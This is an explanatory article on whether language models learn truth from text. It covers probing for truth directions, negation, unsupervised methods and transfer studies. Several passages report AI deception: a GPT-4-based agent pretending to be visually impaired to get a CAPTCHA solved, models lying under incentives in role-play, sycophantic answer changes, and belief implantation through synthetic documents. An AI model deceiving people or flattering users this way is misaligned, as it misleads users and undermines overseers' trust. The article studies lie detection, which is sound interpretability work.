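# Can a language model learn what is true from text alone?

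## What it would mean to learn truth from text

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of books, web pages, articles and forum posts until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Nobody marks the sentences in that collection as true or false, so the training procedure treats "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" alike, as strings of symbols. Yet researchers who look inside trained models often find that true and false statements produce measurably different internal states. Researchers and philosophers disagree over whether this difference amounts to a notion of truth or only reflects how true and false sentences are distributed in writing.

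### How a model processes a sentence

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. This task is called next-token prediction, and the loss measures how badly the model does it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "France" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If "France" came after "Rome is the capital of", where the model might give it a probability of only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

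Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that the average loss falls. If a web page in the collection contains the sentence about Rome, training on that page raises the probability of "France", because "France" is the token on the page. The loss measures only how well the model's predictions fit the text. Most chatbots then go through a second phase, fine-tuning, in which human ratings of whole answers shape the output. Raters may well prefer true answers, so the question of whether text alone can teach truth is clearest for the first phase.

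A language model has a stack of layers between its input and its prediction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes each token as starting out as a list of numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in real models it has thousands of entries. The activation at the last token of "Paris is the capital of France" can hold information about "Paris" and "capital" as well as "France", because attention has moved information from the earlier tokens to the last one.

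Models also rescale activations, a step called layer normalization. In its basic form, it divides a list v by its length, v/‖v‖, which keeps the activation's direction but discards its original length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a property of a sentence from these activations alone. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many statements labelled true or false through the model, such as the Paris sentence (true) and the Rome sentence (false), and stores the activation at the last token of each. The researcher then fits the probe on most of the statements and tests it on the rest. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built an especially simple probe from the difference between the average activation of the true statements (μ⁺) and that of the false ones (μ⁻), θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For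 a new statement, the probe computes σ(θ·x), where x is the statement's activation minus the average activation of its dataset, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the probe works on statements it was not fitted to, θ is a candidate truth direction, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. "Truth signal" is the broader term for anything in the activations that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whether or not it is a single direction.

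A successful probe doesn't necessarily show that the model has already separated true statements from false ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, since the model computed them from that sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn the whole task by itself. The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe available and stop distinguishing between probing and learning the task. Most work on truth instead keeps the probe simple, so that the model must have done most of the separating already, and tests it on subjects that were not in the probe's training data.

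### Three things the difference could be

Suppose a probe does separate the Paris sentence from the Rome sentence. The simplest explanation is that the model has stored which strings are common, and the probe detects how expected each sentence is. "Paris is the capital of France" is surely the more common string. Testing this explanation requires sentences in which the likely text and the true text differ, and Marks and Tegmark found some. Given "China is not a country in", LLaMA-13B's top prediction was "Asia". It also rated "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" as more likely than "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Marks and Tegmark then trained control probes to detect only whether a passage ended in a likely or an unlikely token. These did poorly on negated statements, where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated, and on comparisons of numbers, where the two are roughly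 uncorrelated. Probes trained on true and false statements did better. So for simple statements like these, in that model, the probes detect more than likelihood.

In its extreme form, the frequency record is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with an output for each. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so one way to test whether a model is a look-up table is to give it inputs it cannot have stored. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reviews two such experiments. In one, a model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello, with a quarter of the game tree missing, still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, against 99.99% for a model trained without the gap. In the other, a language model read sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names, then had to name colours from a different part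 of the spectrum. The right name was among its three best guesses 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the experimenters rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing new but kept the relations between colours the same, and 13% when they scrambled the pairs randomly.

A defender of the table can reply that retrieval might be approximate, with new inputs sorted into buckets by the features they share with old ones. Yetman answers that the model has then learned to represent those features, so the reply concedes the point. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the model represents text or the world beyond it, and Yetman deliberately stays neutral on that question.

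A second explanation is that the model has an agreement marker, an internal variable whose value depends on whether a statement fits what the training text as a whole supports. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use this as their working definition of truth in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that occurs with it most often, and they describe the truth that probes find in real models as consistency with the majority of training examples. Unlike a frequency record, which tracks how often a particular wording appears, an agreement marker tracks support for the claim itself, so it should rate "Rome is not the capital of France" as true even if hardly anyone has written that sentence.

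An agreement marker also differs from a representation of what a single passage makes true. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports probes that recover, from a model's activations, whether a short text makes a proposition true, makes it false or leaves it open. For example, the proposition might be that a chest in a story is empty. That value applies only to the one story, whereas an agreement marker reflects agreement across the whole collection of texts.

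The most demanding standard is that the model must have a world representation. This is an internal state that represents, for example, what France is like, and is right or wrong depending on what France is actually like. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a system whose internal states represent the world that produced the text from one that reliably predicts text without regard to what the text is about.

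The obvious way to test whether a model represents the world or only what texts agree on is to change the text but not the world. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each falsehood, they generated 40,000 documents written as if it were true, and trained the model further on those documents mixed with ordinary web text. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They then applied probes trained on unrelated general knowledge. For most kinds of falsehood, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The exceptions were egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

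Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, obtained a similar result with conflicting accounts of one subject. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents that differed only in the main motive they attributed to people who use AI chatbots: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead by fair means, or just finishing the task. Before this training, they had fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored as more true along that direction than the claims from the other three sets. At most one of the four accounts of the main motive can be correct, so in at least three copies the signal matched the training documents rather than the facts.

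We would expect this of an agreement marker. The exception for gravity fits too, since 40,000 documents are few compared with everything else in the training text that depends on the inverse-square law. But the results do not refute a world representation. A person who grew up with forged cookbooks would also be wrong about ovens, but their beliefs would still be about ovens. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, then no special barrier keeps language models from representing the world. Text about France carries information about France, and activations carry information about the text. But such an activation carries information about both the text and France, and this alone does not settle which of them it represents.

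A cleaner test would need a falsehood that the whole of the text supports but the model still marks as false. It is hard to see how training on text alone could produce that, because if any part of the text exposed the falsehood, the text as a whole would not support it. The decisive evidence would have to come through grounding, a connection between words and the world that does not depend on other words. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) contrasts a model that composes a plausible citation from textual pattern alone with one that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. Running the program can show that the model is wrong in a way that no number of further citations would. For a model without such checks, whether an agreement marker could count as a notion of truth depends partly on which philosophical theory of truth one accepts.

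### Representing, using and saying

Much confusion about "what models know" comes from failing to distinguish whether a model represents truth, whether it uses that representation, and whether its output is true.

Probes provide evidence of representation in a thin sense, which is that the activation carries information about the truth value. Yetman defines information as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. For a set of statements that is half true and half false, the truth value has an entropy of one bit, and an activation that allowed perfect sorting would carry that whole bit. But this condition is easy to meet, and the information may go unused. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it as well as about the city's streets, but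 people navigate using only the information about the streets.

Philosophers therefore usually require more than this before they call a state a representation. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary, and if the state helps cause that behaviour. Harding's earlier proposal, which Yetman discusses, requires that the state carry information, that the system use it to perform a task, and that the state be able to misrepresent. Yetman drops the last requirement, arguing that a map with only the highways right will serve a driver who keeps to the highways. This disagreement matters little for truth, because anything that represents truth values can assign a claim the wrong one, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. Their own standard for a belief-like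 representation has four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy on questions where the model should be right, coherence across logically related sentences, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

On all three accounts, representing something in the full sense includes using it. We can still separate the two, because different experiments test them. A probe only reads activations. To find out whether the model relies on what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Marks and Tegmark found good evidence of use in one narrow task, in which LLaMA-13B labeled Spanish translations as true or false. While the model processed correct translations, they subtracted a truth direction that they had obtained from statements about cities. In the most effective version, the model's average answer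 went from TRUE with a probability of 77% to FALSE with a probability of 92%.

The experiments with implanted facts give a reason not to rely on probes alone. Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, with no further training. The standard probes flipped in this case too, but the model often stopped asserting the claim when challenged, while the models trained on documents mostly kept asserting theirs. A probe reading can evidently reflect what the model has just been told as well as what it will keep asserting when challenged.

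A model might represent truth and use that representation, yet still produce falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that accurate beliefs help a system that aims to deceive just as they help one that aims to inform, so the same internal state can lead to opposite answers. Marks and Tegmark cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA. The agent noted in its working that it should not reveal it was a robot, then claimed to have impaired vision. Some researchers still prefer to define belief by output. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a model as believing something if it consistently outputs it, or text to the same effect, when asked directly. This is easy to measure, but it would count a model that lied consistently as believing its lies.

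The gap between representation and output is also why a truth signal would be useful. If a model recommends one job applicant over another and gives its reasons, an employer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether those reasons affected the recommendation. A reliable reading of the activations would offer an independent check. It would be most useful on questions whose answers people don't know, but nobody can test it on those questions, because researchers can train and grade probes only on settled claims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" could not go into a test set, even though one would like to know how a model rates it.

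On settled claims, truth usually coincides with proxies such as being widely believed or accepted by scientists. Marks and Tegmark say that the statements they used do not separate truth from wide belief. A probe that detected acceptance rather than truth would score equally well on these tests, but on an open question it would return the prevailing opinion.

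## How true and false statements are told apart inside trained models

Most of the evidence for a truth signal comes from probes fitted to statements labelled true or false. The choice of statements matters because a probe will pick up any property that separates the two groups, whether or not that property is truth.

### Building a probe

Researchers need to balance the statements so that only truth distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. Marks and Tegmark built one set from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with a true and a false version for each large city on a list. Many large cities are in China. If they had chosen the false countries evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. They therefore drew each false country as often as it occurred among the true statements. When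 two statements are joined by "and" and each is true with probability 1/2, the whole is true only a quarter of the time, so they made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes the whole true half the time.

The next step is to choose which activation to record. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a cue to label it. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied the activations from that run one at a time into the Chicago run. The answer shifted towards TRUE when the copied activation came from the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Activations at the end of the statement looked most promising because by then the model has processed the whole claim but is not yet producing a label. The probes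 use activations from there, recorded without the labelled examples so that nothing in the prompt directs the model to consider truth.

To fit the probe, the simplest method is the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Here is how it works with invented activations that have two entries instead of thousands:

| Statement | Truth value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | (4, 3) |
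| Tokyo is the capital of Japan | True | (2, 5) |
| Rome is the capital of France | False | (0, 2) |
| Madrid is the capital of Japan | False | (2, 2) |

The true statements average μ⁺ = (3, 4) and the false ones μ⁻ = (1, 2), so θ = (2, 2). The average of all four is (2, 3). If "Cairo is the capital of Egypt" produces the activation (3, 3), subtracting the overall average leaves (1, 0), and the dot product with θ is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. The probe's output is σ(2), about 0.88, so it classifies the statement as true. If "Lima is the capital of Egypt" produces (0, 4), the centred activation is (−2, 1), the dot product is −2 and the output is about 0.12.

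Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It adjusts the weights to separate the true and false training statements as cleanly as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the activations also vary with another feature, whose direction partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt its weights to reduce the interference. The result may classify well but differ from the direction along which the model encodes truth. The difference of means does not tilt. When the test statements resemble the training statements, a researcher can still correct for the interference by computing σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is a matrix recording how the entries vary together within the true group and within the false group.

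Finally, the researcher tests the probe on topics that were not in its training data. If a probe trained on statements about cities does well on new statements about cities, that is only weak evidence that it detects truth in general, because activations contain features that correlate with truth only within one topic. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) showed this by removing the main truth-related directions from the activations of LLaMA3-8B. New probes trained on what remained could still separate true from false statements about cities, but those fitted to city statements and their negations no longer worked on other topics.

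### Why early probes failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a more flexible probe, a small neural network. They collected true statements and false ones, such as "The giant anteater is a fish", on six topics, and tested the network on a topic left out of its training. It was highly accurate, which they took as evidence that the language model represents truth internally whatever the subject. But all the training statements were affirmative.

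Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes trained to detect truth could handle negation, using LLaMA 30B (described in their accompanying post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's method did not generalize from affirmative statements to the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe that tracked truth should have changed its output when the truth value changed. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not outside it.

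Marks and Tegmark suggested that the feature might be how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and in affirmative statements about cities, close association goes with truth. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the association is just as close but the statement is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore can't distinguish association from truth. If this is the problem, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because close association then goes with falsehood in half of the statements. Adding negated city statements did improve the probes, mainly on other negated statements. More surprisingly, adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also improved performance on the other datasets, which looked nothing like comparisons of numbers.

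Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" shares with a wrong translation, other than being unlikely text. That does not seem to explain the result, because the control probes trained on likely and unlikely text fail on negated statements, as noted earlier. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.95 for affirmative translations but −0.89 for negated ones.

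These results still left open whether the model has one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. Bürger and colleagues answered this with a simple formula for the activation of a statement:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic and in the same form (affirmative or negated), τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

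A two-dimensional example shows why the early probes failed. Let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe fitted to affirmative statements gets θ = (2, 2). True negated statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Both have a dot product of 0 with θ, so the probe can't tell them apart. If the training set includes all four kinds, the true statements average (1, 0), the false ones average (−1, 0), and θ = (2, 0) sorts everything correctly. If t_P is longer than t_G, say (0, 2), a probe fitted only to affirmative statements gets θ = (2, 4). It scores true negated statements at −6 and false ones at +6, so it gets every negated statement wrong.

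In general, the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements is t_G + t_P, and the one that does so for negated statements is t_G − t_P. Their dot product is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². This fits what Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B, where city statements and their negations separated along opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and along the same direction later still. The formula gives this sequence if t_P is longer than t_G at first and shorter later. Since t_P behaves as close association would, one plausible reading is that the model computes association early and something nearer to truth afterwards.

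Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from affirmative and negated statements on six topics. Along the general direction, t_G, a randomly chosen true statement ranked above a randomly chosen false one with probability 0.98. Their classifier combines t_G with a direction that registers whether a statement is negated, because negated statements need a slightly different threshold. On a topic left out of training, it was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for the difference of means, so the choice of method mattered little once the training data included negations.

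t_G also separated true from false statements when they were joined by "and" or "or" and when they were in German, although none of these were in the training data. This is the best answer to the objection that adding negations fixes only the failure Levinstein and Herrmann happened to find, and that the next kind of sentence will reveal another. Adding the joined statements to the training set improved the results only marginally. Bürger and colleagues allow that other kinds of statement may reveal further structure, and claim only that the truth-related part of the activations has at least two dimensions.

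They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. One of these models was the base version of LLaMA3-8B, which had been trained on next-token prediction but not fine-tuned for chat. The separation is therefore unlikely to come only from human raters rewarding true answers. Ravfogel and colleagues propose how text prediction alone could produce it.

Bürger and colleagues also applied their classifier to lies. They gave the chat version of LLaMA3-8B 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent is selling a house with hidden termites and a buyer asks about pests. The classifier correctly sorted 93.8% of the 104 replies that were clearly truthful or clearly lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression, which had done slightly better on simple statements. Because the termites exist only in the prompt,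 the classifier could not have relied on agreement across the training text to sort these replies correctly. But prompts with an incentive to lie are also worded differently from those without, and they presumably produced most of the lies, so the classifier may have responded partly to the prompt rather than to the reply.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Classification accuracy cannot show which of several good probes, if any, has found the direction the model relies on. Marks and Tegmark compared probes on the translation-labelling task described earlier, using LLaMA-2-13B. They subtracted each probe's truth direction while the model processed correct translations and added it while the model processed incorrect ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

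Each intervention's score measures how far it moved the model's answers. A score of 0 means the answers did not change. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
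| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Logistic regression and the difference of means classified translations about equally well, but the direction found by the difference of means had a far larger effect on the model's output. We would expect this if logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the one the model uses. In LLaMA-2-70B, however, the gap in effect mostly disappeared for directions found from true and false statements.

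The directions found from likely and unlikely text are harder to explain. They classify true and false statements badly, but the difference-of-means version made the model treat many incorrect translations as correct. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because true translations are also likely text. If so, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood. Repeating it on negated translations, where the true statements are not also the likely ones, would be a better test. The directions found from cities and their negations still did better, which is evidence that the model uses something other than likelihood, but this evidence is weaker than it would seem from the 0.85 alone.

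### Finding a direction without labels

All these probes depend on labels, so they can only learn from questions that people have already answered. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model would obey, so searching for a direction that obeys them might find truth.

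Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One member of every pair is true and the other is false. The pairs also differ in their last word, and a probe that merely detected "Yes" would obey the rules perfectly. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training the probe minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

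L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes this. For example, the pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0 + 0.25, while (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0 + 0.01. If the probe classifies both versions as true, at (0.9, 0.9), the loss is 0.64 + 0.81. After training, the probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

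The loss for (0.1, 0.9) is also 0.01. More generally, reversing the sign of the probe's weights and its constant term turns every p into 1 − p. When the probabilities in each pair add up to one, this swaps p⁺ and p⁻ and leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. So the probe can sort statements into two opposed groups, but its training doesn't determine which group is true. When Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, they used whichever assignment scored higher, a choice that uses a small amount of information from the labels.

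They also described how to tell which group is the false one without labels. Suppose "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" fall into different groups. Exactly one of them is true, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, and the group that contains it is the false group. This works in principle if the model and the probe can both handle "and".

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, story completion and common-sense questions. It was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one of the models that, like current chatbots, generates text strictly from left to right, the unlabelled method was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the probe trained with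 labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to give wrong answers while its activations still encoded the right ones. The unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of falsehoods, because the researchers found similar effects when the preceding answers were correct.

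### Other features that satisfy the same rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the central assumption that few features other than truth obey the rules. They showed that any division of questions into two groups gives a feature that obeys them. Suppose h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. This holds even if the groups are questions with an odd number of letters and questions with an even number.

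They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss, if the confidence term treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The conversion replaces p with 1 − p only on questions where the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This is the same sign ambiguity, but for individual questions rather than all of them at once. The conjunction trick fixes the overall sign, but it does not ensure that only truth satisfies the rules.

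These theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that they could be linear probes on real activations, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of which used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and positive or negative film reviews. In one, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes perfectly predicted which word came last. In another, they described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review.

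In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but never stated her opinion on the question at hand. The researchers trained the probe from 50 random starting points, and almost half of the resulting probes gave the answer Alice would have given on texts about companies. Methods that simply group the activations did better here and usually found the correct topic.

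Defenders of the unsupervised approach can reply that training may still favour truth in ordinary text, where nobody adds "Banana" at random. Burns and colleagues had evidence for this. When they ignored the consistency rules and used only the direction along which contrast pairs differed most, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for the full method. Truth, or something close to it, must therefore be prominent in those activations. But the logical rules added only about one percentage point, which undermines the original rationale. The method relies on a hidden assumption that no logical rule guarantees. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies it as the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once normalization has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

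Burns also argued in a separate essay that even if several features obey the rules, there may be so few that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, it helps to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules, such as rules for "and", would not exclude them. Their evidence for this last step is only suggestive. They acknowledge that the probe in the first Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, not what she believed.

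I think the objection refutes the claim that consistency identifies truth, but does little to weaken the case for labelled probes. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, including those with "Banana" and with Alice. So the activations still contained information about the right answer, but another feature had become more prominent. Training with labels rules out features unrelated to those labels, because a probe that detected "Banana" would get half the training answers wrong.

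However, a probe trained on statements labeled true or false could be detecting another feature that matches the labels throughout the training data, perhaps what a character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), probes improved with model capability when prompts told the models to lie, but performed much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed.

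## How far the separation carries to new kinds of statement

The early failures on negation showed that a probe tracking a proxy for truth works only where the proxy correlates with truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites those failures as its reason for prioritizing transfer to unfamiliar data over accuracy on familiar data.

A probe's transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing what a proxy for truth would score on the same test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier given only the words of each statement, not the model's activations. When trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that a large first number goes with truth, which is backwards for "smaller". On the same test, the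 probes were right 7% of the time in LLaMA-2-13B and 55% of the time in LLaMA-2-70B. The paper fairly counts both as substantially better than wording alone, but the 13B probe is still mostly following a proxy, and the 70B probe is close to guessing.

Most studies of transfer report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones. A probe can have a high AUC and still misclassify many statements, because the AUC depends only on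 the ranking. If every true statement of a new kind scored 0.3 and every false one 0.2, the AUC would be 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label all the statements false.

### From simple statements to logic and exam questions

A probe may fail on negated statements because of a flaw in the probe or in the model. To find out which, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared eight models, from Llama-2-7B to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in the most capable model. From Llama-2-13B's chat version onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models rather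 than the probes. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that ranked statements only slightly better than chance would pass.

They also checked whether the probes might be learning the task by themselves. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained parameters with random numbers, probes for statements about animals had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation therefore comes from the model's training.

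In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did less well on "or" statements for three topics. They also worked on trivia questions and on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Putting five worked examples before each exam question generally helped, and giving three of them wrong answers made almost no difference. Probes trained on the exam questions themselves generally did worse on those questions than probes trained on simple statements. This may be because short, unambiguous statements show the direction that separates true from false more clearly.

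A practical test by Bao and colleagues gives a better idea of how strong the signal is. They had the model answer each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were right. They then kept only the 80.3% of answers that a probe classified as true, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the discarded answers were right, but that the probe kept nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers.

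Like Marks and Tegmark's statements, these tests do not separate truth from wide acceptance. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truths. More datasets of the same sort would not help, because their true statements would also be the widely accepted ones.

### Shared directions and specific ones

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (statements that an action is or is not wrong). In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of the five transferred well to the others.

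The result for fiction is evidence about what the direction represents. If the direction marked only facts about the physical world, it should not group "Peter Pan can fly" with the statement about boiling water, because no real Peter Pan can fly. A direction that marked agreement among texts should group them, because the texts that mention Peter Pan agree that he flies. But a model that represents the contents of stories as well as the world could produce the same grouping.

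Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a reply to the same question and biography, changed only so that the user preferred the model's original answer. For the other set, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then added a true or false statement. They counted the true statements as lies because the user now expected falsehoods.

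Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed almost entirely on both sets, with AUCs of about 0.55. The unusual labelling cannot explain the failure with the dishonest-person prompt, because a probe that kept tracking literal truth would have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUC near 0. The score of 0.55 suggests that under this prompt the direction carried little information about either literal truth or compliance with the user. A probe trained on the dishonest-person set did carry some information about truth, since its AUC on the five kinds was about 0.28, or 0.72 with the labels reversed.

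The sycophancy result is harder to interpret, because changing one's answer after hearing from an expert is not always lying. The model changed its answer less often when it had been confident, as a sincere listener would. If it had really revised its answer, a truth probe should score the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues found much the same results when they kept only cases in which the model had been confident, or only those in which its original answer had been correct. This only partly addresses the problem, because even a confident listener can be persuaded.

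A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of statement fail to find it. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because one direction can sort several kinds of statement even if the model encodes each distinction separately. Suppose, in two dimensions, that true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic replies lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 0) sorts only the facts and (0, 1) sorts only the replies, but their sum, (1, 1), sorts both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when they discuss their experiments on the model's output.

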